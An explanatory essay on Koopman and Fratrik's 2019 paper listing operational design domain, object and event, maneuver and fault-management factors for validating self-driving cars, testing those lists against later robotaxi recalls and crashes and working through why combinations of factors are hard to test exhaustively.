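# Koopman and Fratrik's "How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?"

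## The problem the paper addresses

*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* is a four-page paper on the safety of self-driving cars by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Frank Fratrik of Edge Case Research. It is paper 6 in volume 2301 of the CEUR Workshop Proceedings, from SafeAI, a workshop held on 27 January 2019 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Most of the paper lists things a self-driving car may have to cope with, such as sloping roads, funeral processions and out-of-date maps. The lists are meant to keep anyone from declaring a car fully tested when the test plan omits a known problem.

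The authors offer their lists as a starting point for a public master list, which they hope the industry will extend by sharing what it learns. They expect their own version to be incomplete. They base it on their experience with "a variety of autonomous vehicle projects", which they do not name, and they report no experiment, no crash statistics and no count of how often a given item caused trouble. They also do not answer the title's "how many" with a number. Readers therefore have to trust the authors' selection, though most of the items, such as ice or a blown tire, need little proof.

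### Why the usual tests do not suffice

In conventional software, a requirement, such as that the car must stop at a red light, leads to a design, the design leads to code, and a test of the finished system checks the requirement. If the test fails, engineers can trace the failure back to the part at fault. With machine learning, developers collect many labeled images and let a training procedure adjust a model until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes down how to recognize a red light. According to Koopman and Fratrik, training data has replaced the traditional design process, which makes it hard to trace requirements to tests.

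ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, relies on that trail. It assumes that engineers can specify a component completely and check each stage of the work against the specification. Recognizing a pedestrian, the example in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), is hard to specify this way. A specification can cover an unlimited number of cases, including those nobody has yet seen, whereas a training set is a finite and therefore incomplete collection of examples. Reproducing those examples is not an independent check of the model. The model may even have learned accidental details of them, a danger that *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) lists among the obstacles to assuring safety.

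A small number of practitioners have made the same complaint that Koopman and Fratrik made in 2019. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) draws on seven interviews with 19 participants, seven of whom brought up traceability. They said it is hard to find the cause of a missed performance target in a mixture of learned models and ordinary code. They also wanted trace links to extend to datasets, models and driving scenarios.

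With the trail broken, Koopman and Fratrik make a weaker demand, that validation at least ensure the training data and the tests cover all relevant operating conditions. Coverage is not enough to show that a car is safe, since the car may have met a condition many times in training and still handle it badly. But if a condition is absent from both the data and the tests, there are no grounds for confidence that the car can handle it. Checking for such gaps requires a list of the relevant conditions, which the paper sets out to provide.

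### Four terms and a shuttle bus

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do the whole task of driving a vehicle, with no human driver. For example, one could drive a shuttle that carries passengers between a railway station and a hospital.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the designers intend that system to work. For the shuttle, it might be one route through the city, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour, in dry weather or light rain, under the local traffic rules. The standard definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, also includes the presence or absence of particular road or traffic features. For example, the shuttle's designers could require visible lane markings.

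Object and event detection and response (OEDR) means noticing what is on and around the road and what it is doing, and reacting properly. If a woman steps out from behind a parked van, an automated shuttle has to detect her with its sensors, classify her as a pedestrian, predict that she will cross, and brake. Koopman and Fratrik include all of this in OEDR, from perception through planning to the vehicle's movement.

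Validation means showing that the shuttle does what is needed in real operating conditions. It has to stop for the woman in drizzle and in low sun, and also for a child or someone half hidden by an umbrella.

A safety case is the argument that draws such results together. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite the definition in UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which adopted it from the British defense standard Def Stan 00-56. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The main claim in the shuttle's safety case would be that the shuttle is acceptably safe on the hospital route, by day, in nothing worse than light rain. A narrower claim supporting this one would be that the shuttle yields to pedestrians, with test results and an inventory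 of the people in the training data as evidence. Another claim would be that it stops safely if snow begins to fall.

Koopman and Fratrik (2019) do not use the term "safety case", but the ODD is the "given environment" at the end of the definition, so a condition that the designers forgot to consider also leaves a gap in the safety argument. Koopman later objected to this part of the definition. *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (Koopman, 2025) argues that real environments change and that nobody may be able to know them in full, and asks who or what keeps a driverless vehicle within its limits. His proposed definition drops the given environment and requires an argument that the system meets "a comprehensive set of safety constraints".

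### Restricting the domain

Human drivers handle, more or less well, whatever conditions they meet. No developer can gather data on every possible condition, so developers usually choose a narrower ODD. According to Koopman and Fratrik, they can then handle each condition in one of two ways. They can ensure that the vehicle operates safely in it, or they can exclude it from the ODD. If they exclude it, they must ensure that the vehicle recognizes when it is in conditions for which it wasn't validated (an excursion) and limits the danger.

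If the shuttle's developers exclude snow, they no longer need images of snow-covered lane markings or braking tests on ice. This saves a good deal of work, but the shuttle must still detect snow and bring its passengers to a safe stop. With older machines, a person handled that remaining work. Koopman and Widen give the example of a pilot, who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. A vehicle with no driver has to enforce its own limits, both by not setting out in the wrong conditions and by responding safely when conditions change without warning on the road.

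The simplest restriction is a geofence, a boundary on the map that the vehicle may not cross. Two days before the workshop, Koopman announced the paper on his blog, writing that making validation tractable takes "so, so much more" than geofencing. His later post, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* (2019), illustrates the point with Canton Avenue in Pittsburgh, unofficially the steepest street in the world. Its upper half is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. The street is less than four miles from downtown, so a geofence drawn as a wide circle around the city center would include it along with gentler streets.

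Conditions also change within a fixed boundary. In *Operational Design Domain Metrics (Metrics Episode 11)* (2020), Koopman imagines a car designed for Las Vegas in mostly dry weather and perhaps light rain. It occasionally snows there, and when it does, the car is outside its ODD without having left the city. Koopman grants that a geofence reduces the variety a car will meet, but it does not specify what is inside the fence: the state of the road markings, the kinds of vehicles and pedestrians, the local traffic rules, or even whether the trees are in leaf, which can affect how a car locates itself by lidar (ranging with laser light).

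Two later papers on machine learning give the ODD the same importance, and the requirements in both depend on someone having described it well. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), developers need a well-defined and validated ODD from which to sample their data, and a system architecture that prevents inputs from outside the ODD from reaching the learned component. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and its first requirement for a set of tests is that they cover all essential scenarios.

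### The official lists in 2017

The description that Koopman and Fratrik took as their point of comparison is NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, the 2017 guidance of the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It asks developers to define an ODD by at least these items:

- roadway types, such as interstate or local roads
- geographic area, such as city, mountain or desert
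- speed range
- environmental conditions, such as weather and time of day
- "other domain constraints"

The guidance on OEDR is about as brief. A vehicle should detect and respond to other vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, animals and objects that could affect its safe operation. It should also handle foreseeable but less common encounters, such as emergency vehicles, temporary work zones, and police officers or construction workers directing traffic.

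Koopman and Fratrik call typical ODD descriptions of this kind "somewhat simplistic" because of the last item, the "other" constraints. In their experience, these constraints make up a long list that is hard to write without having worked on such vehicles, and safe operation depends on accounting for all of them. Somebody planning the shuttle could quickly fill in the four named items and never think about a street festival on the route.

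That is a fair criticism of the list as a tool for validation, though NHTSA did not present it as one. The agency wrote that an ODD should contain this information "at a minimum", and it pointed developers to longer catalogs, including a set of basic driving competencies from the research group California PATH and NHTSA's own earlier collection of pre-crash scenarios. The whole document is also voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism. The ODD list has nonetheless lasted, and in a 2026 notice, *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, NHTSA still names the 2017 document as its last guidance on the subject. It plans to release replacement chapters in draft, with a year for public comment.

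Besides NHTSA's list, Koopman and Fratrik mention the test scenarios of PEGASUS, a German project on automated driving. They describe their own set of concerns as "much richer", but they don't include an item-by-item comparison that would let a reader check this.

### Where the four axes come from

Koopman and Fratrik add maneuvers and fault management to the ODD and OEDR. Maneuvers include changing lanes and leaving a highway. Fault management concerns what the vehicle does when a sensor or computer fails or reaches its limits. They treat these four groups of factors as the axes of a single space, so validation has to deal with combinations as well as single items. One such combination is a lane change in rain beside a motorcycle while the vehicle's camera is dirty.

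Koopman and Fratrik credit this scheme to "Staplin 2018", but the citation mistakenly combines details of two NHTSA reports. The names and title in their reference list belong to Staplin, Mastromatto and colleagues' *The Effects of Medical Conditions on Driving Performance* (August 2017, DOT HS 812 439). That study of older drivers examined how conditions such as Parkinson's disease and age-related macular degeneration affect driving, and it has nothing to do with automated vehicles. The date and report number they give, September 2018 and DOT HS 812 623, belong to Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka's *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios*, which sets out the same four dimensions. The US transportation library's catalog confirms that the number is Thorn and colleagues'.

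Somebody probably pasted in the citation for the medical study and then corrected only the date and the number. The suggested citation that NHTSA prints at the front of that study contains an oddity, "Kenneth W. Gish, K. W.", which reappears in Koopman and Fratrik's reference list. The mistake does not affect the substance of the paper, but it obscures the source of the four axes, since anyone who looks up the title will find a report about aging drivers. Thorn and colleagues in turn build on earlier work by Koopman and Wagner, *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), when they discuss the difficulties of testing.

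Thorn and colleagues wrote their report for NHTSA as an example of how one might test automated driving systems, and carried out no tests themselves. They describe a test scenario as a position in a four-dimensional matrix. Each dimension works as a checklist, and a tester outlines a test by ticking one or more entries on each list. Their worked example is a low-speed merge by an automated ride-hailing vehicle.

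| Dimension in Thorn and colleagues | Axis in Koopman and Fratrik | Entry for the low-speed merge |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical maneuver behaviors | Maneuvers | Change lanes or merge at low speed |
| ODD elements | ODD | Straight, flat asphalt arterial road with lane markers; 45 mph limit; nominal traffic; clear, dry, daylight |
| OEDR behaviors | OEDR | Detect and respond to vehicles in front, alongside and behind |
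| Failure mode behaviors | Fault management | None |

The tester then specifies which way the vehicle merges, where the sun is, how many other cars there are and how they move. If the test includes a failure, the tester has to say exactly which one and when it happens. Thorn and colleagues suggest unplugging the cable between the GPS antenna and its receiver once the vehicle is moving and before it starts to change lanes.

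Their sample procedure for the merge has twelve versions, with four arrangements of traffic each tested at 15, 25 and 35 miles an hour. In the easiest arrangement, the neighboring lane is empty. The second has one car 20 feet ahead, and the third has one car 25 feet ahead and another 25 feet behind. In the hardest, three cars occupy the lane, one of them level with the test vehicle, and there is no safe room to merge. A trial ends when the test vehicle has merged and stopped at its destination, or when the safety driver on board has to step in. To pass, the vehicle must keep a minimum distance from the other cars, but the report gives that distance only as "X".

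All twelve versions take place in daylight and good weather, with every component working. This is a reasonable sample because Thorn and colleagues use the matrix to describe one test at a time. Koopman and Fratrik use the same four dimensions but argue that developers must account for every combination, including the merge in freezing rain with the GPS cable unplugged, either by showing that the vehicle can handle it or by excluding it from the vehicle's intended operation.

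## What is on the four lists

Koopman and Fratrik present their factors as bullet points without numbering them. If each bullet counts as one factor, there are 50.

| Axis | Group | Factors | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | | 8 | Slope, ice, lane markings, local customs |
| OEDR | Objects | 10 | Guard rails, children, funeral processions |
| OEDR | Events | 7 | Jaywalking, a police pull-over, a herd of animals |
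| Maneuvers | | 4 | Lane changes, car washes, a change of owner |
| Fault management | System limitations | 7 | An overloaded car, a half-filled tanker |
| Fault management | System faults | 8 | A blown tire, mud on a sensor, stale maps |
| Fault management | Fault responses | 6 | Recovery from a fault, resistance to attack |

The bullets vary greatly in scope. One covers falling objects, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. Another is the ability to detect and classify "all relevant objects", which includes most of its own list. The 50 is therefore a count of headings, which isn't enough to work out how many hazards a car will meet or how many tests it needs.

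### Operational design domain

The ODD list begins with physical conditions. Terrain includes slope, friction and camber (the sideways tilt of a road), and Koopman and Fratrik warn that these can change dramatically over a short distance. The weather bullet includes rain and ice, along with glare, vibration and electromagnetic interference, which can all disturb a sensor. Infrastructure includes lanes whose direction depends on the time of day.

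The fourth factor combines traffic law with social norms and how road users signal to one another. Much of this signaling is done through movement, as when a driver at a four-way stop creeps forward to go next or hangs back to let someone else go. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *Event Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a Pittsburgh custom in which the first car in line sometimes turns left as soon as the light turns green, ahead of the oncoming traffic. An automated car programmed with only the written rules would not account for this. A separate factor covers differences between regions and countries, such as blue stop signs, traffic lights mounted sideways, and driving on the other side of the road.

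Map freshness is on the list because a detailed map can go out of date within hours, for example because of construction zones, traffic jams or the temporary rules that apply during a hurricane evacuation. Communication is another factor, including its delays and reliability. The last of the eight is how often the car is likely to encounter each thing. Developers have to decide which rare things, such as toll booths and police traffic stops, the car must be able to handle.

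### Objects and events

A car has to classify an object as well as detect it, because the class helps predict what the object will do next. *Object Detection Considerations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), a blog version of this list, gives the example of pedestrians, who tend to walk into the roadway, unlike bushes.

One of the ten object factors covers false positives and false negatives. A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, and the paper's examples include a bouncing drink can, a steel bridge joint, a cloud of dust and falling leaves. A false negative is a missed object, such as the stationary vehicles that partially automated cars had notoriously hit by 2018. Developers cannot deal with these errors separately. If they make the hospital shuttle quick to brake, it will brake for leaves and the car behind may run into it, but if they make it slower to brake, it may drive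 into a stopped truck.

The list distinguishes permanent obstacles, such as curbs and bridges, from temporary ones, such as spills, landslides and downed power lines. Koopman and Fratrik suggest that, for practical purposes, "temporary" may mean that the obstacle is not on the map. Even if cars share a constantly updated map, some car has to encounter each new obstacle first. Most of the remaining entries are road users, including people who do not realize that a car is driving itself, people who cannot follow the rules because they are injured, drunk or very young, and people who mean harm.

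The seven event factors concern behavior, and one of them is the failure of something to move when it should. For example, the shuttle might stop behind a delivery van that it mistakes for one waiting in traffic, when the driver has gone into a shop. Unless the shuttle can detect that the van should have moved by now, it will sit there until the driver returns. Another entry covers ordinary rule-breaking, including speeding, crossing in the middle of a block, and "parking chairs", which residents of some cities put in the street to reserve a space. An entry on human operators includes how long they take to intervene and the strain of supervising several vehicles at once.

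### Maneuvers

Koopman and Fratrik list four maneuver factors, only one of which covers maneuvers in the usual sense of turning, merging and parking. They argue that the category must also include everything else that happens to a vehicle in use. A second factor is the length and purpose of a trip, including trips with nobody on board. A third is the vehicle's modes and the changes between them, such as startup, refueling, repair, transport on a truck and car washes.

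The paper gives no reason for listing a car wash, but one possible reason is that software still in its driving mode might classify the large brushes approaching from all sides as an imminent collision. Washing could also knock a sensor out of alignment.

The fourth factor, change of ownership, matters because a vehicle is validated for a particular use. If the hospital sells its shuttle to a ski resort, the evidence from a flat city route in light rain does little to support using the shuttle at the resort.

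### Fault management

The fault management list is the longest, with 21 factors. Koopman and Fratrik give two reasons for going beyond traditional functional safety, which deals with component failures. Traditional methods do not necessarily cover situations the designers never planned for, and they may rely on the driver. An engineer can accept a certain fault in an ordinary car because the driver will feel the steering pull, or hear a strange noise, and stop. Without a driver, the automated driving system has to detect the fault, diagnose it and respond. The listed faults include bald tires, an engine stall, smashed insects on a sensor and an empty reservoir of sensor-cleaning fluid.

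The same list includes a less obvious fault, incomplete or biased training data, which the car has from the day it leaves the factory. If the shuttle's developers photographed pedestrians only in summer, the model might do worse with people in heavy coats, even with every component in working order. The paper lists both known and unknown bias. Developers can't check for unknown bias the way they check tire pressure, so the entry is best read as an instruction to keep looking for it.

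The system limitations include changes in what the vehicle can do. A tanker half full of liquid handles differently from an empty one, and a truck may pick up or drop a trailer without human help. The fault responses include what to do when every option will cause some harm, how to bring a failed part back into use, and how to install updates. One entry concerns diagnostic gaps, such as a backup that has failed without anyone noticing, so that the car would keep driving as if the backup still worked.

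### Where the axes overlap

Koopman and Fratrik admit in a footnote that the four axes "have coupling". They chose the axes to fit existing terminology and say that later work should find an orthogonal set, in which each axis can vary independently of the others. One hazard can appear on several lists. For example, the paper includes floods among the temporary obstacles on the OEDR list, but a flood usually also involves heavy rain and a slippery surface, which are ODD factors. If the map still shows the flooded road as open, the outdated map is a fault.

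These entries overlap only partly. A burst water main can flood a street on a dry day, so a developer who excluded heavy rain from the ODD would still have to think about floods. If people divide the work by list, a team responsible for weather and a team responsible for obstacles could each assume that the other had dealt with deep water.

It is also hard to tell whether something is missing from the lists. When Koopman posted the ODD list on his blog as *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems* and asked what he had left out, a reader suggested adding malicious exploitation. The paper already listed malicious behavior among the objects, attacks on the vehicle among the events, and withstanding an attack among the fault responses.

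### Robotaxi failures since 2019

Companies have since put driverless taxis (robotaxis) on public roads in many American cities. A reader can roughly test the lists against the robotaxis' failures by checking whether the paper names each hazard, covers it only under a broad heading, or misses it.

A match under a broad heading is weak evidence, because almost any accident can be made to fit one afterward. For example, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* concerns cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that hit chains, gates and similar barriers, without injuring anyone. The paper lists "structures" and "guard rails". The connection is obvious to anyone who knows about the collisions, but a person planning tests from the list in 2019 might never have thought of stretching a chain across a driveway. Even an exact match shows only that the authors foresaw the hazard. Whether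 the list would have prevented the failure depends on whether the company had overlooked that hazard.

Koopman and Fratrik's lists include flooded roads. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* that the water carried the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt.

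Listing "flood" on a checklist would have added little here, since the software could already recognize the danger. But it did not respond correctly on faster roads, and a test would have had to check that response. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it narrowed the ODD for all 3,791 vehicles by changing its maps and weather rules to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

The four lists include police signals and construction zones, which are the paper's first example of something that makes a map out of date. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars passed signs closing a ramp. Those closures were planned in advance, so fresher map data might have kept the cars out, as the paper's entry would suggest. The other seven happened in the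 San Francisco Bay Area on a single day in May, when cars drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo said the software had failed to recognize the zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to the freeways on 25 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, a recall website's summary. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, all without a collision. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in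 its other markets. Forgetfulness cannot explain the later incidents, because by the autumn Waymo had known about the hazard for months and had already issued one recall.

The new recall for closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo issued a second recall the same day, covering the same number, because its cars did not always stay stopped when police signaled by hand. The paper lists human commands, with civilians directing traffic and police pull-overs as examples. An officer directing traffic is close enough to these examples to count as named, and NHTSA's 2017 guidance explicitly mentioned this case.

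The paper never mentions stopped school buses, though one could place them under its broader headings of special purpose vehicles, traffic laws or children. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had considered this, and its cars did stop, but some drove off too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which included school buses. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it could treat a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus, and move the car to clear the way.

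The entries about updates, which appear on both the maneuver list and the list of fault responses, are therefore the most useful for the Waymo case. Checking the new release against an old hazard might have exposed the fault. Instead, Waymo learned of 12 traffic citations, corrected the software in November and recalled 3,067 vehicles. There were no collisions.

A later case, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. After the correction, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, describes the incident and adds that five other vehicles passed the same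 bus. The paper's entry on operators includes remote ones, but its examples are slow interventions, handovers and lost contact, and do not include a prompt but wrong answer.

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity, and traffic lights went dark. The paper does not mention power cuts, but it lists a broader ODD factor, the availability of traffic lights. Waymo had prepared for individual dark signals. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Sometimes, however, a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up and the cars waited. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars standing in the middle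 of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo concedes that the delays added to the congestion, but it does not say how long they lasted or how many cars were involved.

The lists mostly describe what one vehicle may encounter. A planner using them could easily test a car at a traffic signal that has lost power, see it pass, and never consider what happens when hundreds of cars need help in the same hour. The entry closest to that problem is the one about a single operator supervising several vehicles.

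**A broad heading and the Cruise dragging.** On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) uses an investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what followed. The software had lost track of the woman before the impact and misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which its programmed response was to pull over. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi set off again and dragged her 20 feet, although her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

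Several of the paper's entries fit parts of this accident: injured people, unexpected movements, temporary failures of classification, and incomplete training data. The investigators found that an attentive human driver would have known of an impact and would not have driven on without checking, which also fits the paper's argument about faults that drivers used to notice. But the lists don't include a pedestrian thrown from the next lane or a person trapped under the car. Their example of safety after an accident is the safety of emergency responders.

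Some Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, replies that it is "quite foreseeable" for a car to knock a pedestrian into another lane. He is probably right, but his own 2019 list did not include it, which suggests that such events are much easier to foresee afterward.

**Fireworks are not on the lists.** On 4 July 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove through lit fireworks. One had a passenger, who filmed it, and the other was empty and caught fire (Maxwell, 2026, *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire*). The paper mentions neither fireworks nor fire. It does list street festivals and "uncontrolled moving objects", but these are so broad that if they counted as a match, nearly anything would.

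The same night, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the traffic leaving the display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The paper includes both problems but on different lists, with traffic jams under map freshness and depleted batteries under maintenance faults. The danger came from the combination, since a long jam can drain a battery and a car with a dead battery makes the jam longer.

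## Why the combinations cannot all be tested

Koopman and Fratrik require developers to handle or exclude every tuple, meaning every combination of factors from the four axes. For the hospital shuttle, one tuple might combine light rain, a right turn, a cyclist alongside and a dirty camera.

The developers may have shown that the shuttle can turn right beside a cyclist in light rain, and that it can drive with a dirty camera on a dry, empty road. They still have to test it turning right beside a cyclist in light rain with a dirty camera, or forbid that turn when it is raining and a camera is dirty.

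### What exclusion leaves to do

If the developers forbid the turn, the shuttle has to recognize when the ban applies. Koopman and Fratrik's entry on excursions covers tuples from all four axes, not only crossing a geofence or driving into snow. To recognize the ban's conditions, the shuttle needs to know the weather, its route, the state of its camera and whether a cyclist is there, and it may miss the cyclist because of dirt on the camera.

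The shuttle must also respond safely, and the safe response can depend on other factors. If snow starts while it is crossing a narrow bridge with a bus close behind, it can't simply stop. The developers therefore have to test its response to snow in different kinds of traffic and on different parts of the route.

Excluding conditions from the ODD reduces what developers have to verify only if the vehicle stays inside the ODD. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (2020) proposes four general strategies for ensuring that it does.

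### Rare events in a large fleet

Koopman and Fratrik accept skipping an unlikely combination only if developers rigorously justify its low probability, because something rare for one car happens often across a large fleet.

Suppose a car meets a certain event once in 10 million miles. Somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 770 years. A fleet of 5,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 250 million miles and would meet the event about 25 times a year. These numbers are illustrative, but the fleet's mileage is close to that of a real one. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year.

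In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects each tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of quirks into real problems. His examples for a fleet of a hundred cars include wet concrete and utility poles in the middle of the street. When Waymo had roughly a thousand cars, one carrying a passenger could not handle a road closure caused by a grass fire near San Francisco, and a police officer had to get in and move the car.

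People also easily underestimate how often two conditions occur together. Suppose it rains during 5% of the shuttle's driving time and the camera is dirty during 2% of it. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.1% of the time. But mud from wet roads can dirty the camera. If the camera is dirty during 20% of the rainy driving, the two coincide 1% of the time, ten times as often.

### Safe singly, dangerous together

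Testing a car on one factor at a time is not enough. Koopman and Fratrik warn that some combinations of factors have "unexpected and dangerous results" even when developers have dealt with each factor separately.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers prepare for a failed camera by having the shuttle rely on lidar. They also prepare for thick spray, which can interfere with lidar, by having it rely on the camera. Both plans work in tests. But if the camera fails in thick spray, each plan relies on a sensor impaired by the other problem, and the shuttle cannot detect its surroundings properly.

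### How many combinations there are

As a rough illustration, one can count each of the paper's 50 bullets as a single factor and take one from each axis, in the order ODD, OEDR, maneuvers and fault management:

8 × 17 × 4 × 21 = 11,424 tuples

If each tuple needed twelve versions, as the low-speed merge does in Thorn and colleagues' report, there would be 137,088 tests. That is far too many to run on a test track, though a simulator could run them.

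But several factors from one axis can apply at once, as when it rains on a steep hill. If each of the 50 factors is either present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰ cases, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. A simulator running a million cases a second would take almost 36 years to finish.

A narrow ODD is valuable because each factor that developers exclude halves the number of cases. Excluding ten leaves 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹², which the same simulator could finish in 13 days. In practice the reduction would be smaller, since the developers would also have to test what the car does when it meets an excluded factor.

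None of these figures is an estimate of how many tests a real car needs. They are too high in some ways, because the factors are not independent and many of the cases cannot occur. Some factors cannot be absent, since every road has some slope and some friction. The figures are also too low, because one bullet can cover rain, ice and glare, each of which comes in many degrees. Timing adds more cases, because a tire that bursts halfway through a lane change is a different problem from one that bursts before it.

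### Testing the riskiest combinations first

Thorn and colleagues suggest using simulation and ranking tests by risk. A common measure of risk is how often a situation occurs multiplied by how much harm it could do. The shuttle's developers would then test a child running into the road before testing a parking chair.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but somebody has to estimate the risk of a combination before testing it. If the shuttle passes separate tests with a failed camera and in thick spray, its engineers may well give the combination a low priority. Simulation has a similar weakness, because spray confuses a simulated lidar only if a programmer has made it do so, and a programmer who knew about that problem would probably have warned the engineers already.

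### Covering every pair

Combinatorial testing, a method from ordinary software, includes every small combination of factors, such as every pair, in at least one test instead of trying every complete combination. Fifty on/off factors form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has four settings: both factors present, only the first, only the second, or neither. Nine tests can cover all 4,900 settings.

One test leaves out every factor, which covers "neither" for every pair. The tester includes each factor in five of the other eight tests, choosing a different set of five for each factor. There are 56 ways to choose five tests out of eight, enough for 50 factors. Any two of these sets must overlap, so at least one test includes both factors. Since the two sets are the same size but not identical, there is also a test with only the first factor and a test with only the second.

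Gyula Katona, and independently Daniel Kleitman and Joel Spencer, proved in 1973 that no arrangement can do better. Eight tests can cover the pairs of at most 35 factors.

The nine tests would be hard to carry out with a car. Eight of them would include about 31 factors each on average, and many of those factors could not occur together. A car that stopped at a flood would never reach a funeral procession on the other side, so the test would not show how it handles the procession. If the car crashed, engineers would have about 31 possible causes to investigate. Leaving out impossible combinations can increase the number of tests, and so can allowing factors to have more than two values. If two factors have ten values each, trying all their pairs takes at least 100 tests.

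The nine tests also miss most larger combinations. Any six on/off factors have 64 settings, so nine tests leave at least 55 of them untried. How much this matters depends on how many factors must combine to cause a failure. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this in several kinds of software. Single factors and pairs accounted for 97% of the failures in medical devices but only 70% in a web server. None of the failures they studied required more than six factors.

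This finding suggests that testers of ordinary software can stop at combinations of six. It is weaker evidence about a learned model that recognizes pedestrians, because the model's output can depend on many details of an image at once.

### Describing the combinations formally

Other researchers try to describe the combinations precisely enough for a computer to work with them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, starts with a set of attributes, each with a range of possible values. If the attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and the presence of pedestrians (true or false), there are six tuples. Together they make up the operational domain, the whole world that the model describes:

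operational domain = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Each D is the set of values one attribute can take. The ODD is the part of this domain that satisfies a written specification. If the specification requires a motorway without pedestrians, only one of the six tuples is in the ODD. While driving, the car measures the current value of each attribute and checks whether the resulting tuple satisfies the specification. If it doesn't, the car is outside its ODD.

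Shakeri's notation includes "and" and "not", so developers can exclude a combination without excluding its parts. For example, they could allow rain and cyclists separately but rule out the two together. The notation fits Koopman and Fratrik's rule well, although Shakeri's definition of the domain covers the car's surroundings and not its faults. Developers would therefore have to add the state of the camera as an attribute to rule out rain with a dirty camera.

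A specification may also omit an attribute. Shakeri describes a "permissive assumption", which allows every value of an omitted attribute. If the shuttle's specification does not mention street festivals, the shuttle is allowed to drive into one. That is the opposite of what Koopman and Fratrik want, because it treats a factor everyone forgot as one the developers approved. Shakeri notes that a stricter assumption is possible. But a car cannot enforce a limit on something it cannot measure. Shakeri gives the example of a car that cannot detect smoke.

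A formal ODD describes where a car may drive but not what it must be able to do there. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) try to fill this gap in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*. They work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, but they present their scheme as an illustration and not as the company's own process. They list 21 behaviors: eight for highways, eight for cities, and five for hubs such as freight depots. They then combine each behavior with conditions from the PEGASUS project's six-layer model, which covers roads, signs and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, the environment and digital information.

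The paper's worked example is a truck changing lanes on a three-lane highway at night. It is raining, the road is slippery, and a car is cutting into the target lane, 1.5 seconds from a collision. The truck passes the test if it keeps a minimum gap, stays within a limit on sideways acceleration and settles in the center of its new lane within three seconds. The minimum gap is 20% larger than usual because of the rain and darkness.

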